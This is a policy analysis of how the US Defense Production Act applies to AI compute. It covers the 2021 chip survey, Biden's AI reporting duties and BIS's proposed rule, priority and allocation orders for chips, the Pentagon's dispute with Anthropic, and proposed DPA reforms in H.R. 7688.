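Companies also had other reasons to comply. Raimondo called the executives herself, and a company might not want to offend an official who could soon be handing out billions of dollars in subsidies. Buyers such as General Motors needed no threat because they wanted the government to understand their problem. The effect of the DPA warning alone is therefore impossible to measure.

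It had much less effect on what the companies disclosed. TSMC said in October that it would withhold client data, and it did so in November. Samsung left out its inventory levels as well, although the department had asked for them directly and offered to keep them confidential. Hyundai and Kia reportedly sent nothing, and there is no public sign that they faced consequences.

Raimondo admitted in January 2022 that "in a few instances" the department "didn't really get what we needed". She said officials would go back to those companies individually and repeated that she could use her legal authority, but she would not name them. A month earlier she had told Marketplace that compulsion was unnecessary because the shortage was easing. She would reconsider if companies refused to supply data or if she saw hoarding, price gouging or falling production. She had no specific numbers in mind, which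 made it easier for companies to guess that a partial answer would be enough.

A compulsory survey could have gotten more information from TSMC and Samsung, at least from their American operations. It would have helped less where companies did not know the answers. About half of the companies in the compulsory 2024 survey of older chips could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024). The results of that survey took 11 months to appear.

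## Reporting duties for AI developers under the same law

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to use the DPA's power to collect information to require reports from developers of the largest AI models and owners of large computing clusters. The department ran one compulsory survey, in early 2024, before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No general federal duty to report compute has replaced it.

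### Who had to report

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose AI models that could pose serious security risks, had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how they secured them
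- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon

Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The reporting duties covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The duties covered a computing cluster if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

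At full speed, a cluster of that size would need 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a cluster reaches 40 percent of its theoretical speed and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip could do in 2023.

| Chips in the cluster | Theoretical operations per second | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations | Owner reports the cluster? |
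|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 58 | No |
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 29 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 10²¹ | 2.9 | Yes |

A company with 50,000 chips could still train a model large enough to report. But a company with three separate clusters of 90,000 chips each would not have to report any of them, despite owning 270,000 chips. The limits were better suited to finding the largest training runs than to counting the country's chips.

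### One survey and an unfinished rule

The Commerce Department issued its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, on January 26, 2024. It went to companies that the department had identified as developing or planning to develop the largest models. According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), the companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for safety tests. Their results may therefore have been hard to compare.

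By October 2024, companies had told the department about their red-team results, large computing clusters and plans to train powerful models, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The White House did not say how many companies had answered. There is no public record of a refusal, but the law makes survey answers confidential, so a partial answer could easily have stayed secret. The gaps in the 2021 chip data became known largely because companies and their governments talked about them.

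The department proposed a permanent version in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the January collection a "pilot survey". Under the proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), reporting would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run or cluster above the limits, including those it planned for the next six months.
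2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one.
4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The bureau also changed the definition of a cluster. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. It raised the minimum network speed to more than 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one.

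Even with quarterly reports, a company could still have planned and finished a fast project before the bureau learned of it. Suppose a company decided on May 1 to begin a 29-day training run on June 1. The run would end on June 29, but the next notification would not be due until July 15. The bureau would have known beforehand only if the company had already been planning the run when it filed in April.

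Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* called the proposal a good first step but warned that a quarterly snapshot had limited use without more context. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds. The thresholds were easy to check, but they measured the computation used to train a model, not what the model could do.

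The rule was still only a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### How it differed from the chip request

The bureau had learned in 2021 what companies leave out when an answer is voluntary. It designed the AI reports very differently.

| | 2021 chip request | January 2024 AI survey | Proposed AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | No | Yes | Yes |
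| Frequency | Once | Once | Every quarter |
| Main subject | Past sales, current stocks and orders | Current and planned AI development | Current work and plans for the next six months |
| Who would answer | Any company in the world | Companies the bureau identified | Americans, US organizations and individuals in the United States |
| Expected respondents | 100 | Not published | Zero to 15 |
| Expected work for companies | 4 hours per response | Not published | 5,000 hours a year in total |

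If 15 companies had shared those 5,000 hours equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year on its reports. The bureau's range of zero to 15 companies was strangely vague, since it had just surveyed the industry, but it may have been keeping the survey answers confidential.

Foreign companies mattered less than they had for chips, because American companies were building many of the largest models. But the rule, as worded, would have covered the foreign branches of US companies and not the subsidiaries they had set up under foreign law. An American company might therefore not have had to report a cluster in Ireland if an Irish subsidiary owned it.

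Even confidential answers could hurt a company's business. Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, told senators in July 2024 that the department draws on DPA surveys when it uses export controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, 2026).

### A survey or a form of regulation?

At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, challenged Raimondo on the legal basis, arguing that the DPA was meant to secure munitions in wartime and that AI developers were not part of the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that modern defense was "not tanks and missiles" but also AI, chips, data centers and drones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), an opponent's account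 of the exchange, adds that there was no shortage of AI to fix and that the reports would not increase production.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes a fuller case against the duty. The act gives the president wide discretion to collect information, but only to enforce or administer the act, whose purpose is to ensure that defense goods are available. Mehra argues that the AI reports looked more like preparation for future regulation. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in broad statutory language.

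Part of this argument is unfair to the order. Mehra describes the order's purpose partly in terms of discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, but those come from its general statements of policy. The reporting section covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and AI models that could copy themselves, all of which are much more clearly connected to national defense.

The bureau used its proposed rule to answer the legal objection. It said that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build the most advanced models, and whether those models were reliable and secure. The government could then decide whether to support more development, a traditional use of the act.

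The statute's text also supports the bureau's case for requiring continuing reports. It says that the power to obtain information "includes" studies of the industrial base, which suggests that the power covers other things too. The president can use it "by regulation" and can require companies to keep records. Both provisions fit a recurring duty to report at least as well as they fit a single questionnaire.

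The government's stated purpose was harder to defend. Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, told Boak that officials wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar". This sounds like product regulation, though neither the order's reporting section nor the proposed rule gave the department power to block a release.

The duty to report clusters had the strongest legal basis, because a cluster's location and computing power are measures of industrial capacity, much like the number of machines in a factory. A future survey limited to compute would avoid most of the objections to asking about safety tests.

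No court appears to have settled the dispute. The foundation sued in January 2024, but only to obtain records about why the administration had used emergency powers (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach*, 2024). The survey still set a precedent. When the Pentagon threatened to use the act's stronger powers against the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, Rozenshtein wrote that Biden's order made it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

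### What officials would know in a compute emergency

If officials suddenly needed computing power for urgent defense work, or had to find the data center running a dangerous model, they would need to know who held the chips, what kind they were, where they were and who was using them. The owner's name alone would not be enough, because a cloud company may own chips in someone else's building and rent them to an AI developer.

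| What officials need | What Biden's order covered | What is available now |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | Owners of clusters above the limit | Answers from early 2024, company announcements |
| Which chips | Total computing power of each cluster | Estimates of production, export licenses for some chips sent abroad |
| Where they are | Location of each cluster | Answers from early 2024, company announcements |
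| Who is using them | Developers' own training, but not cloud companies' customers | No regular federal report |

Total computing power is a poor substitute for a list of chips. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ operations a second could have 100,000 older chips or 40,000 that are two and a half times as fast, and some urgent work might run well on only one of the two kinds. The bureau could have asked for more detail in its follow-up questions, but the order did not require it.

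Biden's order did tell the department to propose a rule, under a different law, requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The department had a draft by January 2024. Even if finished, the rule would not have covered American customers, who would matter most in a domestic emergency.

The 2024 answers are nearly three years old and probably leave out most of the chips in use. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited a think tank's estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips that year. The estimate indicates the scale, but an official could not use it to locate data centers.

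Export licensing gives the department more reliable information about some chips, because its reviewers consider the technology, the user, the destination and the intended use. But a company does not need an export license to install chips in the United States.

#### Today's federal and state reports

Current federal policy is about AI models, not the chips they run on. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Whether a model is covered depends on its hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A related memorandum tells security agencies to work with industry on protecting data centers, which could include sharing information. Google, xAI and Microsoft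 had already agreed to let the government test new models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

Officials may know more than they have disclosed. The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked for the text of the voluntary framework, the names of its participants and its legal basis in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). It sued in September, alleging in the *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the government was running its controls on advanced models almost entirely in secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether participating companies also share data on their compute.

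State laws add little. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, when a comparable Illinois law also takes effect, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An incident report might warn officials of a problem with a model, but these duties are not designed to produce an inventory of chips.

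#### How quickly the department could ask again

The department could rebuild its list without reviving Biden's order. Trump revoked the instruction to survey AI companies but left the department's general survey power in place, though that power will lapse unless Congress renews the DPA. The bureau had also planned to collect the quarterly AI reports under a clearance it already held for industrial surveys, and using that clearance could again save time.

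Even so, the last survey took 88 days to send, and a new one would have to reach cloud companies and data center owners as well as AI developers. In an emergency, officials would probably start by phoning the largest companies, much as FEMA got data from six medical distributors within days in March 2020. The bureau could make those calls more useful by drafting the questions in advance and keeping a current list of contacts.

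## Priority and allocation orders over AI compute

In an emergency, officials might need the country's AI chips for the government's own work, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. They might also want to move chips from one private user to another, say from an advertising company to a hospital network, or to stop someone's use altogether because a model running on the chips is doing damage. Title I of the DPA gives the government a strong legal basis to claim compute it wants to buy, but a much weaker basis to shut down a model.

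### Which order fits which aim

| Aim | Order | What a cloud provider would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get compute for the government now | Rated order | Rent the government chips before it serves unrated customers | Companies that rent chips to nobody may be able to refuse |
| Get compute for the government later | Allocation order reserving capacity | Keep chips free for rated orders still to come | The chips may sit idle in the meantime |
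| Move compute between private users | Rating on a private contract, or an allocation order directing chips to a user | Serve the hospital network first | Officials have to choose among private customers |
| Stop a use | Allocation order forbidding the use or capping it at zero | End the job and refuse to restart it | The user may go to another provider |

A rated order is a bad way to stop a dangerous model. The provider decides which unrated customers lose their chips to the government, so it might displace a harmless customer and leave the model running. Officials would have to explicitly forbid running the model and send the order to every provider that might host it.

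Rated orders also work better on cloud companies than on AI developers that keep their chips for their own models. A cloud company already rents out chips, so the government would be asking for its ordinary service. Some developers don't offer that service, and the Commerce Department's rules, which Rozenshtein quotes, normally let a company reject a rated order for "a service not performed". To get those developers' chips, the department would have to override the exemption or issue an allocation order for the data center itself, since the act lets the president allocate facilities as well as materials and services.

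#### What the president must find first

Title I allows the government to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the president first finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing "appreciable hardship" in that market.

As an example of the second finding, suppose the government suddenly needs a third of the country's AI chips and tries to rent them at market prices. It would outbid hospitals, banks and small companies, which would lose service with little warning. The president could reasonably find that planned rationing would do less harm. If the government needed only 1 percent of the chips, it could probably just rent them, and the finding would be hard to defend.

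Officials may be able to avoid making the findings. An order to one company about one job hardly controls "general distribution". The requirement also covers only "material", and although a chip is a material, renting one out looks more like a service. However, the act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, so a court might treat chip rental the same way as chips. No court appears to have decided the question for compute.

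An order to halt a model would be the hardest to justify under the findings the act requires, because a model can be dangerous even when chips are not scarce. The closest pandemic precedent is FEMA's export rule, which let the government stop companies from shipping masks abroad without buying the masks itself. But that rule kept masks for Americans who needed them, while halting a model would not supply anyone with anything. Defenders of such an order would have to rely on the act's broad language about allocating services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary or appropriate.

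### A rated order for 20,000 chips

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 chips, 90 percent of them in use. A federal agency places a rated order for 20,000 chips for 30 days, starting tomorrow. The provider can supply 10,000 idle chips, but it has to take the other 10,000 from customers with unrated orders. Its only other customer, a defense contractor, keeps its chips because it placed an earlier order with the same rating.

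| User | Chips before the order | If the provider cuts unrated customers in proportion | If it cuts only the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, rated | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Defense contractor, rated earlier | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI developer training a model | 40,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 |
| Chatbot company answering users | 25,000 | 21,875 | 25,000 |
| Hospitals and other businesses | 15,000 | 13,125 | 15,000 |
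| Idle | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The unrated customers lose 10,000 of their 80,000 chips, or one in eight. The rating doesn't determine how they share the loss, so the provider would probably take chips first from customers whose contracts allow interruptions.

The choice matters because some customers can catch up later and others can't. If the whole cut falls on the training run, the AI developer loses 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days of work. Once it has all 40,000 chips back, it can make that up in 7.5 days, assuming the work divides evenly among them, so the model is finished about a week late. The chatbot company can't catch up this way because its users need answers when they ask. Hospitals could be worse off still if they use the chips to read scans. Officials could direct the provider to cut the training run, but they would need to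 know who was using the chips and for what, and no regular federal report includes that information.

The example also overstates how many idle chips the agency could use. A provider keeps some in reserve for breakdowns and surges in demand, and others may be scattered across buildings in groups too small for a job that needs thousands of linked chips. If the agency can use only 4,000 of the 10,000 idle chips, the provider has to take 16,000 from its unrated customers, or one in five.

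A priority rating that puts idle AI chips to use increases the total amount of work done, unlike most priority ratings on ventilators. Once every chip is busy, giving one user more chips means taking them from another, and ratings for several users start to cancel each other out, as they did for vaccine makers.

### Chips that do not exist yet

The agency could order 20,000 new chips instead. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but pay others to manufacture them. A foundry makes the processor, a memory company makes the fast memory that sits beside it, and a packaging plant joins the two. Somebody then has to install the finished chips in a data center with enough electricity.

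Suppose the processors take 14 weeks and the memory, made at the same time, takes 20, including the time each order waits in line. Packaging then takes three weeks and installation four, so the agency gets its working chips after 27 weeks.

| Where the rating saves five weeks | Processors ready | Memory ready | Chips working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Week 14 | Week 20 | Week 27 |
| At the foundry only | Week 9 | Week 20 | Week 27 |
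| At the memory company only | Week 14 | Week 15 | Week 22 |
| At both | Week 9 | Week 15 | Week 22 |

A priority rating on a foundry order does not get AI chips delivered sooner if the memory is late. The rating would have to apply to the slowest supplier, which may be abroad. Most advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan, and two of the largest memory makers are South Korean. As with car chips in 2021, the US government could not count on enforcing a rating in either place.

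The agency could save months by taking chips that are almost finished. An American designer or server maker could fill the rated order from its next shipment and make another customer wait. But this is much the same as taking running chips from a cloud company, and the agency may also not have a building and power supply ready for the chips, as the waiting customer probably does.

#### Electricity

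The administration has used the DPA to increase the supply of energy, which data centers also need, by funding capacity rather than issuing orders. In April 2026, Trump issued a series of determinations that made energy projects eligible for Title III money, including one for natural gas and another for transformers, transmission lines and other grid equipment. Congress had already set aside $1 billion in July 2025, available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists what the Energy Department had done with the program by late October.

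| Project | Funding announced |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Appalachian Power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution Pipeline, carrying gas from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Expansion of a Delek oil refinery in Texas | Not yet specified |

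The announced amounts total up to $592 million, 84 percent of it for coal. The projects include a coal export terminal, which won't power any American data center. Officials cited energy security and lower bills to justify the projects, and several of the October announcements featured Republicans in contested elections.

The transmission project is more relevant. It should add about 290 megawatts of capacity over two years. That could power 145,000 chips if a data center could use all of it and each chip needed 2 kilowatts, including cooling. This would help the industry grow, but it would come much too late for an emergency that starts this month.

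### Seconds to stop a job, days to decide

GM had to refit a plant and find suppliers for more than 700 parts before it could build ventilators. A working data center can switch customers without doing either. AI chips can run many programs, so the provider can save the old customer's work, clear its data and load the new customer's software. This might take hours if the new customer's software already runs on that provider's system. Classified work could take much longer because it may need a secure building and staff with clearances.

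Stopping a job can be faster still. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That time is measured from the company's own internal order. A federal order would take longer because it would first have to reach someone at OpenAI with the authority to give the internal order, and that person would probably want a lawyer to review the federal order first.

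| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system stops a job's output after a halt order | Within 35 seconds |
| Shortest deadline HHS's rules allow for accepting an emergency rated order | 6 hours |
| FEMA's mask rule, from Trump's memorandum to taking effect | 4 days |
| GM's ventilators, from Trump's memorandum to a contract | 12 days |
| Commerce's AI survey, from Biden's order to sending it | 88 days |

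Slow decisions did little harm in the case of GM's ventilators because manufacturing took much longer. The 12 days between Trump's memorandum and GM's contract were about 8 percent of the 157 days between the memorandum and the last ventilator. If the government took 12 days to agree on a contract for compute and the provider then needed one day to hand over the chips, negotiating the contract would account for 92 percent of the wait.

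Officials would have to settle much the same terms as they did with GM, including quantity and price. Price might be easier to settle than it was for ventilators, because cloud companies already have rates for renting chips. Officials would also need a written determination that the work was necessary or appropriate to national defense, unless an existing program covered it. An allocation order that controlled the wider market would need the presidential findings as well.

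A company could also go to court. Rozenshtein thinks it would most likely comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, so a company due to lose chips for a month might get them back in the first week.

If a model were doing serious damage, officials would probably call the company before drafting an order. A formal order would still help a willing company, because the act would protect it from lawsuits by the customers it had cut off.

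### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use Title I against Anthropic in February 2026, in a dispute over an AI model rather than chips. It had agreed to a contract that barred the military from using Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not accept the new terms by that Friday.

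Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued the next day that the answer depended on what exactly the Pentagon was demanding.

| Possible demand | Is it an existing product? | His view of the government's case |
|---|---|---|
| The usual Claude service, ahead of other customers | Yes | Well established |
| Claude without the contract's restrictions | Disputed | Uncertain, arguably leaning the government's way |
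| Claude retrained to remove its safeguards | Probably not | Doubtful |

Priority access was never in dispute. The government regularly uses priority ratings to buy software and computing services, and in this case a rating would have put its order ahead of other customers' orders for a product Anthropic already sold.

The argument over the restrictions depends on whether they are part of the product. The government could say that it was only asking for different terms, because Claude is the same model whatever the contract allows. Anthropic could say that an unrestricted version would be a new product, because it doesn't sell one to anyone. The company could also point to the rule that lets a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that rule. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side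 has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably helps the government.

Retraining is harder to describe as a change of terms because Anthropic would have to make something new. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that if Congress wanted to compel companies to supply products they don't ordinarily make, the law should say so clearly. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have read the act more broadly. The government could also cite the act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. Forced retraining would also raise free speech questions if courts treated a developer's training choices as expression.

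The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. One judge refused, saying the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The government relied on a much weaker law in those cases, so it would start from a better position under the DPA.

Most orders for compute would be on the safer side of this line, because a cloud company that rents out chips already sells what the government wants. It is less clear where an order falls if the government wants the chips for a use the provider bans, such as surveillance. An order to link several clusters in a way the company had never offered would look more like a demand for a new product.

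The Pentagon abandoned the threat and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two positions were hard to reconcile, since a DPA order would have treated the company's technology as essential to national defense. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation 2–1 in September and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Those rulings concern other laws, so they leave the reach of Title I as uncertain as it was in February.

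### The report about Nvidia's board

In November 2026, the DPA came up in a dispute over Nvidia's leadership rather than a shortage. Chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned, and the board reinstated him on November 23. Three days later, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and other Pentagon leaders had weighed invoking the act as leverage to get Huang his job back, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. A Pentagon official denied that Hegseth or his senior officials had made any such proposal.

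The act does not let the president choose a company's executives, but an administration official told the Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military projects. This is plausible as a threat, because Nvidia would have fewer chips for its best customers if it had to use some of its foundry supply to fill a rated order.

It would be much weaker as a legal order. A rating has to promote the national defense, and Nvidia could argue that officials were using the rating to punish its board. The company might also refuse to make military products it had never sold. But it would have to make those arguments in court while its customers wondered whether their chips would arrive.

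Even if the report is right, outsiders cannot tell whether the idea affected the board. Trump and Vice President JD Vance had both intervened personally, and Vance had helped assure the directors that the administration did not consider Huang a national security threat. That assurance could easily have mattered more to them than an order that had not been issued.

Baker writes that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." Threats to use the Act have had mixed results. The 2021 threat probably persuaded more chip companies to answer the Commerce Department's questions, though several withheld the most useful data. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic but did not get the terms it wanted.

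### What H.R. 7688 would change

The House bill to renew the DPA until September 2031 would also change the government's powers over compute. The version that left committee, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would amend Title I in several places.

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for using ratings and allocations | "Necessary or appropriate" to promote national defense | "Necessary" |
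| Controlling general civilian distribution | Two presidential findings | The same findings, plus a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency |
| How long such controls can last | No set limit | One year, plus up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that the extension is essential |
| Maximum fine for violations | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Agencies' rules on priorities and allocations | No specific waiver for critical technologies | Agencies may waive or revise rules to buy critical technologies or minerals faster |

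The reach of the emergency requirement is unclear. The Congressional Research Service reads it as a condition for using Title I at all, but the bill puts it in the subsection on controlling general distribution in the civilian market. Read literally, the requirement would not stop the Pentagon from placing a rated order for 20,000 chips, or from threatening one company over its contract, when no emergency was in force.

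The requirement would also be fairly easy to meet. A president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress, and would then only have to show that the order addressed the emergency. The time limit is a firmer restraint. A year and a half might be long enough to ration chips during a cyberattack, but the limit would rule out using the act to decide permanently who may train large models.

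The waiver, by contrast, could make it easier for the government to demand chips from a developer that keeps them all for itself. If AI chips or cloud services fell within the bill's definition of critical technologies, an agency might be able to waive the rule that lets companies reject orders for services they don't provide. Baker's objection would remain, because waiving a regulation does not change what the statute authorizes.

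The House Financial Services Committee voted unanimously for the bill on March 4, 2026, and reported it to the full House six weeks later, according to *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. In June the bill's sponsor, the Ohio Republican Warren Davidson, proposed adding it to the annual defense bill. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), contains the same limits on Title I. It would also let the president waive regulations to speed up permits for infrastructure needed to produce critical technologies, which might help chip factories.

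In July the House added a renewal of the DPA through 2031 to the defense bill (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). It passed the whole bill by only 216–212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). The narrow vote is weak evidence about support for the DPA provisions, which were a small part of a large and contentious bill.

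Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on December 7, four days before the current powers expire, that negotiators had ended the weekend without a government funding deal. A California congressman expected both the funding and defense bills to come out that day. Congress could put Davidson's changes in either bill, extend the existing act for a few more months, or let it lapse.

### How far the pandemic comparison goes

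The comparison is closest when chips are already in use, because a rated order for compute would then take capacity from other customers. A hospital's scan-reading software could lose its chips to a federal agency, much as Horizon's thyroid drug lost its production slots to COVID-19 vaccines.

Foreign production is also a constraint. The US government would depend on Taiwan and South Korea for new AI chips, much as it depended on China for many of 3M's respirators. It has more power over chips already installed in American data centers.

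The government might also be short of experienced staff again. An order for military compute could go through Pentagon staff who place priority ratings every day, but a civilian order to move chips to hospitals would probably go through the Commerce Department, which rarely places them.

The comparison between ventilators and compute is weaker when an agency misjudges how much it needs. HHS ordered too many ventilators in 2020 and later canceled some of the contracts. If an agency takes 20,000 chips and needs only 5,000, it can return the rest the same day. But unused computing time can't be stored, so a compute reserve loses some every hour it sits idle, while a ventilator in a warehouse remains useful for years.

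Borders restrict compute less than they restricted masks. Customs officers could hold a box of respirators at an airport, but a company that loses its chips in Virginia can rent some in another country and send its software there over the internet. An order to stop a model would be much less effective if the developer, or someone who had stolen a copy, could start it again abroad.

In 2020 the companies mostly argued with the government about prices, exports and delivery dates. None of the ventilator makers objected to how doctors would use the machines. Anthropic objected to the intended use, and a cloud company ordered to supply chips for surveillance might object for the same reason. A higher price or a later deadline would not settle that kind of dispute.
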